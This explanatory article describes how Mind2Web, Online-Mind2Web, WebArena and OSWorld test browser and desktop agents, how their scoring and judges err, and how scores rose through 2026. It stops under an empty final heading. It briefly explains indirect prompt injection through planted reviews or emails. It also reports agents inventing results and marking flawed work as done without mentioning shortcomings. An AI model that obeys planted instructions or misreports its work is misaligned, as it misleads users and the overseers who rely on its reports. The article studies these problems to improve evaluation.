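# Web and computer-use agent benchmarks: what Mind2Web, WebArena, OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena test, and how long their tasks are

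## How benchmarks for browser and desktop agents work

A computer-use agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and act on a web page or screen. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as a question about an old order or an instruction to rename a folder, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it signals that it has finished or reaches its turn limit. A benchmark for these agents is a fixed set of requests and a method for scoring each attempt. Four widely used benchmarks are Mind2Web and WebArena, which cover work in a browser, and OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena, which cover a whole desktop with its applications and files.

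Three questions about these benchmarks matter both to people who build agents and to people who worry about them. The first is what the benchmarks test, since a success rate means little to anyone who doesn't know what the tasks require. The second is why an agent failed. The model may have misread the page, the software around it may have garbled a click, or the scoring program may have rejected a good answer. The third is what the benchmarks can teach about security, especially about indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the attacker doesn't address the agent directly but places instructions in content it will read while working, such as a product review, an email or a file. The attack works if the agent treats those instructions as part of its task and acts on them.

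### One episode, step by step

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a working online shop with about 90,000 products and a test customer who has placed more than 35 orders over two years. One sample task is to answer the question "When was the last time I bought shampoo". The agent starts logged in to the customer's account. The example below shows how a successful attempt could run. Its commands are WebArena's own, but the pages, element numbers and date are invented.

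| Step | What the agent reads, much shortened | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop home page, with `[12] link 'My Account'` | `click [12]` |
| 2 | Account page, with `[203] link 'My Orders'` | `click [203]` |
| 3 | List of orders, newest first, with dates but no product names | `click [311]`, the newest order |
| 4 | Order page: a lamp and some toothpaste | `go_back` |
| 5 | The list of orders again | `click [318]`, the next order |
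| 6 | Order page dated January 3, 2023: shampoo | `stop [January 3, 2023]` |

The question is the instruction. Each row is a step, in which the agent receives an observation and issues an action, and the whole run from the home page to the `stop` command is an episode. The length of this task could be counted as six steps or as five new observations, because the fifth row shows a list the agent has already read.

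At every step, the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested received the page text, its address, the list of open tabs, the user's question and the previous action. The page text would include any seller's notes and customer reviews alongside the buttons and dates, so an attacker could use a note or review to give the agent instructions, which is called indirect prompt injection.

### The formal description

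Zhou and colleagues write the environment, which is everything outside the agent, as

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent can take, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations it can receive. A state is the full condition of the websites, including database records that no open page displays. The transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$ gives the next state from the current state and an action. It is deterministic, so the same click in the same state always has the same result. This assumption is reasonable for websites that the researchers host and can reset, but much weaker for the live web.

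At step $t$ the agent has the instruction $i$ (Zhou and colleagues call it the intent), the current observation $o_t$, its earlier actions $\mathbf{a}_1^{t-1}$ and its earlier observations $\mathbf{o}_1^{t-1}$. From these it produces an action $a_t$. The environment moves to the state $s_{t+1}$ and returns the observation $o_{t+1}$, and the cycle begins again. At the end, a reward function

$$r(\mathbf{a}_1^T, \mathbf{s}_1^T)$$

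gives the score, where $T$ is the last step, $\mathbf{a}_1^T$ the whole sequence of actions and $\mathbf{s}_1^T$ the whole sequence of states. For the shampoo question, what counts is the date inside the final `stop` action. For an instruction to place an order, it would be whether the order now exists in the shop's database.

This formula does not include the agent's observations. Two agents that give the same correct answer therefore get the same score, even if one opened two pages and the other opened twenty, or if one read a planted instruction and ignored it while the other never came across it. Finding out what an agent read along the way requires checking the record of the episode.

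*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a desktop in nearly the same terms. Its reward can take any value from 0 to 1, so a half-finished task may earn partial credit.

### What the agent reads and what it can do

An agent can observe a web page as raw HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. Raw HTML is the page's source code, which the browser holds as a tree of nested elements. It is complete but very long. Pages in the *Mind2Web* dataset (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) have an average of 1,135 elements. An accessibility tree is a more compact listing drawn from the same source. It keeps the elements that matter for displaying the page and gives each one's role, text and a few properties, as in `[1757] button 'Add to Cart'`. A screenshot is an image of the page as a person would see it.

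A text listing loses much of the layout, while a screenshot omits the labels and hidden attributes in the code and anything below the visible part of the page. Xie and colleagues found that a desktop's unprocessed accessibility tree ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read), so they filtered it before giving it to a model. They also tried Set-of-Mark, a hybrid that draws numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can name a box instead of working out where to click.

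The format of an agent's observations affects how it acts. Given a numbered list of elements, the agent clicks by choosing one from the list. With only a screenshot, it has to supply coordinates, and a good plan can fail because a click lands slightly off target. WebArena's actions fall into three groups: operations on an element or the page (click, hover, type, press a key, scroll), operations on tabs, and navigation to a URL or back and forward through the browsing history. The agent ends the episode with the `stop` command, which includes its answer, or "N/A" if it concludes that the task is impossible. In OSWorld, the agent writes short Python snippets that move the mouse and press keys, and it has three special commands: `WAIT`, `DONE`, and `FAIL` for a task that cannot succeed.

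In newer software, a single step can contain several actions. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform where the model can issue several mouse or keyboard commands in one turn, and every command returns a screenshot plus any text the environment produces. An agent that clicks a field, types a name and presses Enter in a single turn has taken one step and performed three actions.

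### Step budgets and the harness

Every benchmark run has a step budget, the maximum number of steps before the software ends the episode, because a confused agent could otherwise scroll up and down forever. The original WebArena experiments allowed 30 steps. They also ended an episode early if the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in OSWorld, which they considered enough for most tasks. Later studies used different budgets. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) used 15 and 25 steps on 165 tasks selected from WebArena, and *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 turns on OSWorld tasks. Success rates on the same tasks may therefore come from runs whose budgets differ more than threefold.

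The budget is one setting of the harness, the software around the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the model's input, one executes its action and collects the next observation, and one determines when to stop. By this definition, an agent is a model plus its harness, and a score measures the two together. For example, the harness controls how much history the model sees. In the formal description above, the agent can draw on its entire history, but the harness in the first WebArena experiments passed on only the previous action, and the one in OSWorld passed on the three most recent observations and actions.

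The action interface, the format in which a model has to write actions such as clicks, can change which of two models scores higher. Zhao and colleagues ran models on 55 fixed OSWorld tasks and changed only this interface. One version had a single tool with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. The other had separate functions for clicking, dragging and typing, with coordinates in pixels. Qwen3.8 Flash Next averaged 81.64 points out of 100 with the single tool and 28.90 with the separate functions, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.72 with the single tool and 87.66 with the separate functions.

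In one task, for example, Qwen inserted a sound file into a presentation in 13 turns using the single tool. With the separate functions, it wrote its coordinates as `x=[780], y=[126]`, and the interface did not accept the square brackets. After three such attempts, the harness ended the episode with a score of zero, before the model had clicked anything. This was admittedly harsh, since the harness repeated the request each time without explaining the error. When Zhao and colleagues added error messages, the model recovered from the vast majority of its format errors. But a table of success rates would not distinguish the original zero from a failure to understand presentations.

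For CUA-Lite, Zhou and colleagues instead wrote a separate harness for each of 14 model families. No model has to use an unfamiliar format, but any comparison of models from different families also compares their harnesses.

### Three ways of scoring an attempt

**Offline evaluation**, which Mind2Web uses, compares a model's predicted actions with recorded ones without carrying them out. Deng and colleagues had people perform tasks on real websites and saved the pages and actions. The model predicts each next action from the current page and the correct earlier actions, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. A step succeeds if the model picks an acceptable element and the right operation on it, and a task succeeds only if all its steps do.

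Suppose the person in the recording found the shampoo order through "My Account", but the agent starts with the shop's search box. Searching might lead to the same order page, but the recording doesn't include that route, so the attempt fails immediately. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their scoring accepts equivalent elements within a page, but not a different path through the site.

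**Execution-based evaluation** lets the agent act, then runs a program to check its answer or the resulting state. The agent can take any route to a correct result, but it is difficult to write a program that identifies correct results reliably. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebArena task in which the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. If the agent correctly replies in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, the program rejects the answer because it accepts only the words "Acadia National Park".

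Such cases are not rare. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 recorded attempts from five web benchmarks, including WebArena, and compared the labels with the official verdicts. The official programs passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. On WebArena, the programs' verdicts also placed Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts' labels placed it behind. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that benchmarks had recorded as failures. Five of the 23 from WebArena and eight of the 57 from OSWorld had done what the task required. The percentages in the two studies are not comparable, since one is a share of true successes and the other a share of recorded failures. The samples per benchmark are small, and because the second audit covered only recorded failures, it cannot show how often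 a program passes a failed attempt.

Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's failures in four set-ups of WebArena-Lite and reclassified 9 to 14 of the 165 tasks in each as successes. Sometimes the agent had the right answer but ended the episode incorrectly. In one run, it worked out a driving time by the fourth step but then wrote its final action in an invalid format.

In **judgement by a model**, another language model reads the record of an episode and decides whether the agent succeeded. This method needs no separate checking program for each task, so it suits live websites, where pages change and fixed checks soon go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a three-stage judge in *An Illusion of Progress?*. It lists the requirements in the instruction, rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the high-scoring ones, then reaches a verdict from those screenshots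 and the list of actions. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, the judge agreed with human reviewers 85.7% of the time.

The judge sees a selection of screenshots because the last one alone may not show the evidence. If the agent reads the shampoo date, clicks back to the order list and then answers, the last screenshot doesn't show the shampoo, and a judge that sees only that screenshot may reject a correct answer. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the ways judges miss true successes on phones, along with changes that leave no visible trace, such as deleting a database entry.

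Some judges are too generous and others too strict. The ones that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025 were mostly too generous, and one of them passed an agent that had put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it. The judges based on text-generating models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) were much stricter. On 292 of the same recorded attempts, they recognised only 35 to 65% of the true successes, though they were given only text and no screenshots. Verdicts may also be unstable. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating scoring programs, also audits the official scoring of several benchmarks. The audit covered 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, where one model judges every answer. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of them when it received exactly the same input again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

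## Mind2Web: predicting recorded actions, and its version on live websites

Mind2Web compares each action a model predicts with one that a person recorded, so it needs no checking program or judge. Deng and colleagues built it to test whether one model could work on any website, including sites absent from its training data. Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 benchmark, reuses many of Mind2Web's tasks but has agents carry out the instructions on live websites. The two benchmarks measure different abilities, and their scores are not comparable.

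### How people recorded the tasks

Deng and colleagues divided five broad areas (travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information) into 31 domains and picked popular US websites in each, 137 in all. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to invent tasks for these sites. ChatGPT supplied sample tasks as inspiration, and the researchers rejected proposals that were too close to the samples. Workers had to describe a goal, such as "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?", without giving the steps, such as typing the city into a box, pressing the search button and opening the tab for tomorrow.

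Workers also demonstrated the tasks. They first explored the website and practised, closing pop-ups and clearing any CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep bots out). Then they returned to the home page and recorded the task one action at a time, selecting an element and choosing what to do with it. The final dataset has three operations: click, type, and select an option from a menu. For actions that would affect other people, such as posting a comment or booking an appointment, workers could choose a "fake" click, which the software recorded but did not carry out. The software also saved a copy of the page at each step.

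The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings. They threw out 61, reworded 390 instructions to match what the worker had done, and cut unnecessary steps from 187 recordings. The remaining 2,350 tasks average 7.3 actions. This cleaning made the recordings easier to score but less like ordinary browsing, because they contain few adverts to dismiss and no mistakes to recover from.

### Scoring one step at a time

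At each step, the model receives the instruction, the saved page and the worker's earlier actions. It then predicts the next element and operation. Deng and colleagues report four measures:

- **Element accuracy** is the share of steps on which the model picks the recorded element or an equivalent one, such as the text inside a button.
- **Operation F1** measures how well the predicted operation matches the recorded one, including any text to type or option to select. It balances the share of predicted words that are correct against the share of correct words that the model predicted. If the worker typed "New York" and the model proposes "New York City", it gets partial credit.
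- **Step success rate** is the share of steps on which both the element and the operation are right, with no partial credit.
- **Task success rate** is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

In symbols, let $N$ be the number of tasks and $n_i$ the number of recorded steps in task $i$. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets step $j$ of that task right and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{step success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}x_{ij}, \qquad \text{task success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}x_{ij}$$

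The step success rate is averaged within each task first and then across tasks, so a task with fourteen steps counts the same as a task with three. The task success rate counts a task as successful only if every step is correct.

Suppose the recording for the weather question has three steps: type "New York" in the location box, click the search button, and click the tab for tomorrow. A model gets the first step right. On the second, it chooses "New York, NY" from a list of suggestions. This step counts as wrong, even though it would have led to the same forecast on the real site. For the third step, the model receives the page that loaded after the worker clicked the search button, and correctly picks the tab. Its step success on this task is two out of three, and its task success is zero.

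The example shows two distortions that push the score in opposite directions. The model failed the task because of a choice that would have worked, as in the shampoo search described earlier. But it was also given the correct history, so its mistakes didn't carry over to later steps. Unlike a working agent, it didn't have to notice that it was on the wrong page, go back, or decide when it had finished. A model's task success rate on Mind2Web could therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on the live site.

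Every model tested on a given task also receives the same saved pages in the same order, because the worker's route determined them.

### The first results

Deng and colleagues trained models on 1,009 of the tasks and used the rest for three tests, each further from the training data than the one before:

- **New task:** 252 tasks on websites that also appear in the training data.
- **New website:** 177 tasks on websites the model hasn't seen, in familiar areas such as travel or shopping.
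- **New domain:** 912 tasks from two areas, information and service, that they left out of training entirely.

MindAct, the system in the Mind2Web paper, used a small model to filter each page down to 50 candidate elements. A larger model then chose among them by answering multiple-choice questions. The table gives step success first and task success second, in percent.

| Larger model | New task | New website | New domain |
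|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on Mind2Web | 52.0 / 5.2 | 38.9 / 5.1 | 39.6 / 2.9 |
| Flan-T5 L, trained on Mind2Web | 50.3 / 7.1 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 37.3 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4, given three examples | 36.2 / 2.0 | 30.1 / 2.0 | 26.4 / 2.0 |

The best model got about half of the steps right but completed only about 13 of the 252 tasks, because it made at least one error in most of them. The smaller Flan-T5 got slightly fewer steps right but completed about 18 tasks, though a difference of five tasks is too small to rank the two. GPT-4's results are even less precise. Because of its cost, Deng and colleagues ran it on only 50 tasks per test, so each task counts for 2.0%.

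The trained models' step success rate was over ten points lower on unfamiliar websites than on familiar ones, but hardly fell further when the domain was unfamiliar too. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came mainly from differences in website design, and much less from differences in subject matter. These figures are for models from 2023 and are of historical interest only.

### Putting the tasks back on live websites

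Mind2Web uses saved pages, which don't change when the live websites do. When Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web for their 2025 paper, they found that 47% either no longer worked or had recordings that no longer matched the site. They built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites: 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from an earlier update called Mind2Web-Live and 75 new ones. They left out vague instructions and websites whose CAPTCHAs kept agents from finishing.

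Xue and colleagues sort the 300 tasks by reference length, the number of steps a human annotator needed: 83 are easy (1 to 5 steps), 143 are medium (6 to 10) and 74 are hard (11 or more). An agent may take many more steps than the annotator on the same task.

An agent starts on the given website and is told not to use Google Search. It can take any route, and its clicks take effect on the live site. In the original study, at least two people judged every attempt from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, the three-stage automatic judge described earlier, for developers who can't afford human reviewers. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the leaderboard, tells developers using either method to leave the agent's final answer out of the record they submit. Agents sometimes describe results they never obtained, which may mislead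 a judge.

### How far scores fell in 2025

Before Online-Mind2Web, developers often tested on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. The makers of two agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, had reported success rates close to 90% on it. On Online-Mind2Web, human reviewers judged that Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and Browser Use completed 30.0%. The other three agents in the study scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, with the highest score going to SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

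Part of the explanation is that WebVoyager was easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a minimal agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, where it solved nearly 50% of easy tasks and 3% of hard ones. The other part is lenient scoring. WebVoyager's automatic judge takes the agent's final answer into account, and Xue and colleagues found that invented answers often led it to pass failed attempts.

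All six agents did worse on longer tasks. On average, success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, but its overall score was much lower, mostly because of failures on the medium and hard tasks. Errors with filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or overlooking a date limit, made up 57.7% of Operator's failures.

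### Scores up to late 2026

The gap closed quickly. By August 2026, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* listed a human-judged score of 97.7% for an agent from the startup Hark. Yutori sells a competing agent, so it had no reason to overstate Hark's score. Careerflow, which now carries out the benchmark's official human reviews, breaks down the human-judged results by difficulty in *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*.

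| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% | 69.0% |
| Yutori Navigator, November 2025 preview | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Hark Handoff | 100% | 95.04% | 100% | 97.67% |

Success rates used to drop steeply from easy to hard tasks, but that gap has almost disappeared. Hark's agent completed every hard task and failed only some medium ones.

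Some of the rise could come from changes in the test. According to the maintainers' log for *Online-Mind2Web*, they replaced 36 tasks in November 2025 and another ten by early January 2026, because websites had changed or begun to block agents. They tried to choose new tasks of similar length on the same websites. Even if all 46 replacements had turned impossible tasks into trivial ones, they would account for about 15 of the 36 points between Operator's score and Hark's. Developers may also have tuned their agents to these tasks, which are public, although the maintainers ask developers not to train on them.

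A separate test suggests that the progress extends beyond one familiar set of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. A fixed program checks the saved files, so no judge has to interpret screenshots. The top three models scored 98%, but the agents often failed to report their own errors. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no shortcoming.

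Models need a suitable harness to reach such scores. Princeton's HAL leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* covers 2025 models run in two standard harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. GPT-5 completed 42.33% of the tasks in SeeAct and 32.00% in Browser Use. A developer using the same model as Hark in a different harness might therefore score well below 97.7%.

### What a score near 100% can and can't show

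The human-judged results are good evidence that the best agents can complete short tasks on popular websites when the instruction is clear and no CAPTCHA blocks them. In 2025, most agents failed more than half of these tasks.

The leading agents' scores are now too close to show which agent is better. On 300 tasks, 97.7% means seven failures and 97.3% means eight, so one changed verdict could change the ranking. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who labelled attempts for AgentRewardBench agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. Careerflow uses several reviewers per task and a further check to reduce this problem. It also charges developers $3,500 for a full review and passes part of the fee to the university group behind the benchmark. These payments are a reason to make the individual verdicts public,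 though they are not evidence of bias.

Automatic judging is not accurate enough for scores in this range. WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of verdicts in the original study. At that rate, it would misjudge about 43 of 300 tasks, six times the number of Hark's failures. In total scores, wrongly passed attempts cancel out wrongly failed ones, which is how WebJudge could come within 3.8 points of the success rates from human review on average while getting one verdict in seven wrong. But the errors don't always cancel. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Yutori's earlier Navigator at 78.7% by human review and 64.7% by WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction, with WebJudge passing at least 22% of failed attempts in their tests.

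Newer judges are better. The one in *WebRetriever* (2026) also examines the requests that the browser sends to the website, which helps it check whether the agent applied a filter. It agreed with people on 97.0% of attempts by three of the 2025 agents. At that rate, it would still give nine wrong verdicts on 300 tasks, more than the seven failures it would have to find.

Near-perfect scores also don't show how agents would handle a hostile page. Online-Mind2Web tests whether an agent completes the user's task on ordinary websites, where nobody has planted instructions for the agent. An agent that would obey such instructions can therefore score as well as one that would ignore them.

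The results also don't carry over to much longer tasks. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that each involve several websites, such as planning a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums. In April 2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 44.5% of them and took 81 steps per task on average. Steel.dev lists an agent built on the same model at 90.53% on Online-Mind2Web. The gap is only approximate because the harnesses and scoring methods differ, and stronger models have come out since. The longer tasks were also harder to judge. On 120 attempts at the *Odysseys* tasks, the judge from Online-Mind2Web agreed with people only 75.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 92.6% when Jang and colleagues split each task into separate requirements, had a model check them one by one, and passed only attempts that met them all.

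## WebArena: working websites with programmed checks

WebArena's researchers host its websites themselves, so the benchmark avoids the upkeep that Online-Mind2Web needs. After an agent places an order or deletes a post, the researchers can restore the site to its starting state.

### The websites

Zhou and colleagues looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories to see what kinds of website they used most. They then set up one working site of each of four kinds:

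- an online shop, with products in more than 300 categories
- a discussion forum, with 127,390 posts in 95 communities modelled on Reddit's
- a copy of GitLab, where programmers store code and review each other's changes, with 300 projects
- the back office of a shop, where the owner manages products, orders and customers

Agents can also consult a map of the north-eastern United States, an offline copy of the English Wikipedia from May 2023, and the user manuals for GitLab and the shop software.

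On the shop, forum, GitLab and back-office sites, the agent starts logged in as a user with a history. The GitLab user maintains several popular projects, and the back-office user is an owner who can change anything. Tasks can therefore refer to "my" orders or "my" projects, which a new account wouldn't have.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the site's software, database and content. To reset a site, a researcher deletes the running copy and starts a new one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Security researchers have built attack tests on the same sites because they can plant hostile text in a page and repeat the attack under identical conditions.

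### 812 tasks from 241 templates

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks as templates with blanks. For example, changing the site names in "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" makes a new task. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, about 3.3 each. The researchers avoided tasks an agent could finish in one or two actions.

The tasks fall into three types. In information seeking, the agent has to find an answer, as in the shampoo question. In site navigation, it has to reach a particular page, as in "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" (a merge request is a proposed change to a project's code). In content and configuration, it has to change something on the site, for example by posting on the forum to ask whether a visitor to New York needs a car.

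Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" requires copying one code project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires copying every project the company has. In Zhou and colleagues' first experiments, the models had some success on 61 templates, but GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four of them.

### How the programs score an attempt

WebArena has four kinds of check. The table gives an example of each.

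| Check | Task | What the program requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" and nothing else |
| Required phrases | Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Model-judged match | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 considers the answer equivalent to 2h58min on foot and 21min by car |
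| Inspection of the site | Ask on the forum whether a visitor needs a car in New York | The newest post is in the "nyc" community and contains "a car in NYC" |

The first three checks compare the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Exact match is the strictest and can reject a correct answer written as a full sentence, as in the Acadia example. Checking for required phrases avoids this, but an answer that listed ten customers would pass if Sean Miller and his address were among them. For answers that people can write in many ways, such as dates and durations, the program uses GPT-4 to judge whether the agent's answer means the same thing as the reference. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 39.

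The fourth check examines the website's content rather than what the agent says it did. For the New York question, the program finds the address of the newest post, opens that page and searches the text for the required words. The address also shows whether the post is in the right community. For other tasks, the program retrieves the content with a database query or a request to the website's programming interface. It inspects only the content it was written to retrieve, so it wouldn't detect that an agent had posted the question correctly but also deleted an old post.

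### Tasks that nobody can complete

Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible. In one, the agent has to find the shop's contact number, which the website doesn't give. The right response is "N/A", and an agent that makes up a number fails. The published success rates imply that there are 36 such tasks, so an agent that always answered "N/A" would score 4.4%. That is close to the 5.05% scored by Google's text-bison-001, the weakest model in the original study.

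These tasks test whether an agent stops when a task is impossible, but the results depended heavily on the instructions. Zhou and colleagues first told the models to stop if they believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Without it, GPT-4 identified fewer of the impossible tasks (16 instead of 28) but completed more of the feasible ones (101 instead of 67), and its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

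The 14.41% was the best agent result in the 2023 paper and is now only of historical interest. Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 tasks, each from a different template. They knew technical terms, such as "merge request", that many ordinary users wouldn't. They completed 78.24% of the tasks, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and took 110 seconds per task on average. About half of their failures were slips, such as giving a distance when the question asked for a travel time or leaving part of a form empty.

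### The best scores on the original tasks

By early 2026, the best agents scored almost as high as the students. The table shows selected results from Steel.dev's list as of October 2026.

| Agent | Main model | Score | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTactix | DeepSeek v3.2 | 74.3% | February 2026 |
| OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | January 2026 |
| ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% | December 2025 |
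| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | February 2026 |
| OpenAI Operator | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 58.1% | January 2025 |

The top agents are elaborate systems built around a model. WebTactix uses DeepSeek v3.2 in several separate roles, including extracting information, planning and deciding. It explores different courses of action with a tree search. OpAgent uses Gemini 3 Pro to plan, review and summarise the work, and a second model trained to locate the items to click.

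The harness a model runs in can add more than ten points to its score. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 42.8% for GPT-4o on WebArena, while Steel.dev lists 54.6% for GPT-4o in a harness called WebOperator. The two runs may have used different versions of GPT-4o, which could explain part of the gap.

Small differences between the top scores mean little, because developers count tasks and judge answers differently. WebTactix's developers left 13 of the 812 tasks out of the total, and their agent completed 594. If those 13 count as failures, its score is 73.2%. *Surfer 2* (2025) gave its agent extra instructions for each category of site and had five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether an answer was correct. Since September 2024, WebArena's official leaderboard has required developers to submit a record of every step their agent takes, so other researchers can at least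 check what it did.

### What a perfect agent could have scored

Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark. Miyai and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 684 tasks that don't use the map. They then checked by hand the 229 tasks that all three models failed, and found errors in about 134 of them.

In 75 of the tasks, the instruction was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong. One task was "Buy the highest rated product from the category within a budget under $20". An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and failed, because the reference answer was that the site can't sort by rating and the category has too many products to check. In the other 59 tasks, the scoring was faulty. For instance, the program required an exact match even though the agent had not been told to reply with only the answer.

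Miyai and colleagues put the share of flawed tasks at 20%, based on 134 of the 684 tasks that don't use the map (19.6%). The share would be 16.5% of all 812 tasks, but only if the map tasks, which the review didn't cover, had no errors.

If a perfect agent failed all 134 flawed tasks and passed the rest, it would score 550 out of 684, or 80.4%. This matches Miyai and colleagues' estimate that scores would get stuck at around 80%. The true limit could be somewhat higher or lower:

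- **Higher, if the agent guesses the format.** A correct answer can still pass many of the 59 tasks with scoring faults if the agent happens to word it as the program expects. If it passed all of them, its score would be 89.0%. A developer who has studied the scoring programs could gain several points just by telling the agent to keep its answers short.
- **Lower, if there are more errors.** The researchers reviewed only tasks that all three models failed. A task with a wrong reference answer would have escaped them if one of the models had made the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

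Miyai and colleagues report that the search on WebArena's map has been faulty since April 2025 and no longer shows results for locations. An agent can still answer some map questions from memory, such as which airports are near a museum in Pittsburgh, but then the task no longer tests browsing.

The best scores are therefore already close to the limit, so the original WebArena is of little use for ranking today's agents. Miyai and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 got similar scores on WebArena in the same harness, but scored 23.1%, 36.8% and 48.3% on WebChoreArena, a set of 532 more tedious tasks that the researchers wrote for the same four main sites. A typical task is to add up the number of comments on the top 40 forum posts. People completed only 50.2% of a sample of these tasks, and failed mostly because they miscounted or overlooked part of the instruction.

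### WebArena-Verified

Researchers at the software company ServiceNow reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks and corrected instructions, reference answers and scoring programs, but kept the original websites. The *WebArena-Verified* documentation describes the new scoring, which no longer uses a model to grade results.

The agent now gives its answer as a form with fixed fields. For the task "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023", it has to state what kind of task it performed (retrieving data, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded, and the count for each month. The program converts "Jan" and "January" to the same word before it compares the answer with the reference. For an impossible task, the agent has to choose a reason, such as a missing item or a lack of permission, where it could previously just answer "N/A".

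The program also reads a recording of the browser's requests to the website. If the task is to open the user's to-do list on GitLab, the recording has to include a request for that page. The program uses only the form and the recording, so researchers can rescore an old run without starting the websites.

The new scoring corrects both false passes and false failures. In the original, an agent that had to retrieve some data could pass by reaching the right page. Now it must also report the data. *WebArena Verified*, the paper behind the release, reports that the new scoring reduced wrongly rejected attempts by about 11% on the one agent tested. The paper also recommends averaging results by template, so that a template with many versions doesn't count for more than the others.

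Checking the browser's requests can fail an agent that completes a task correctly through the website's programming interface, because the agent may not send the request that the check requires. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) therefore couldn't use all of the new checks for its agent, and built a common scoring system for 581 of the tasks. The problem is milder than the one with Mind2Web's recordings, because an agent in a browser can still reach the same request through different clicks.

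ServiceNow also offers a shorter "Hard" version. It has 258 tasks in the current release but 137 in the paper, so two "Hard" scores may come from different sets of tasks.

### Scores on the repaired version

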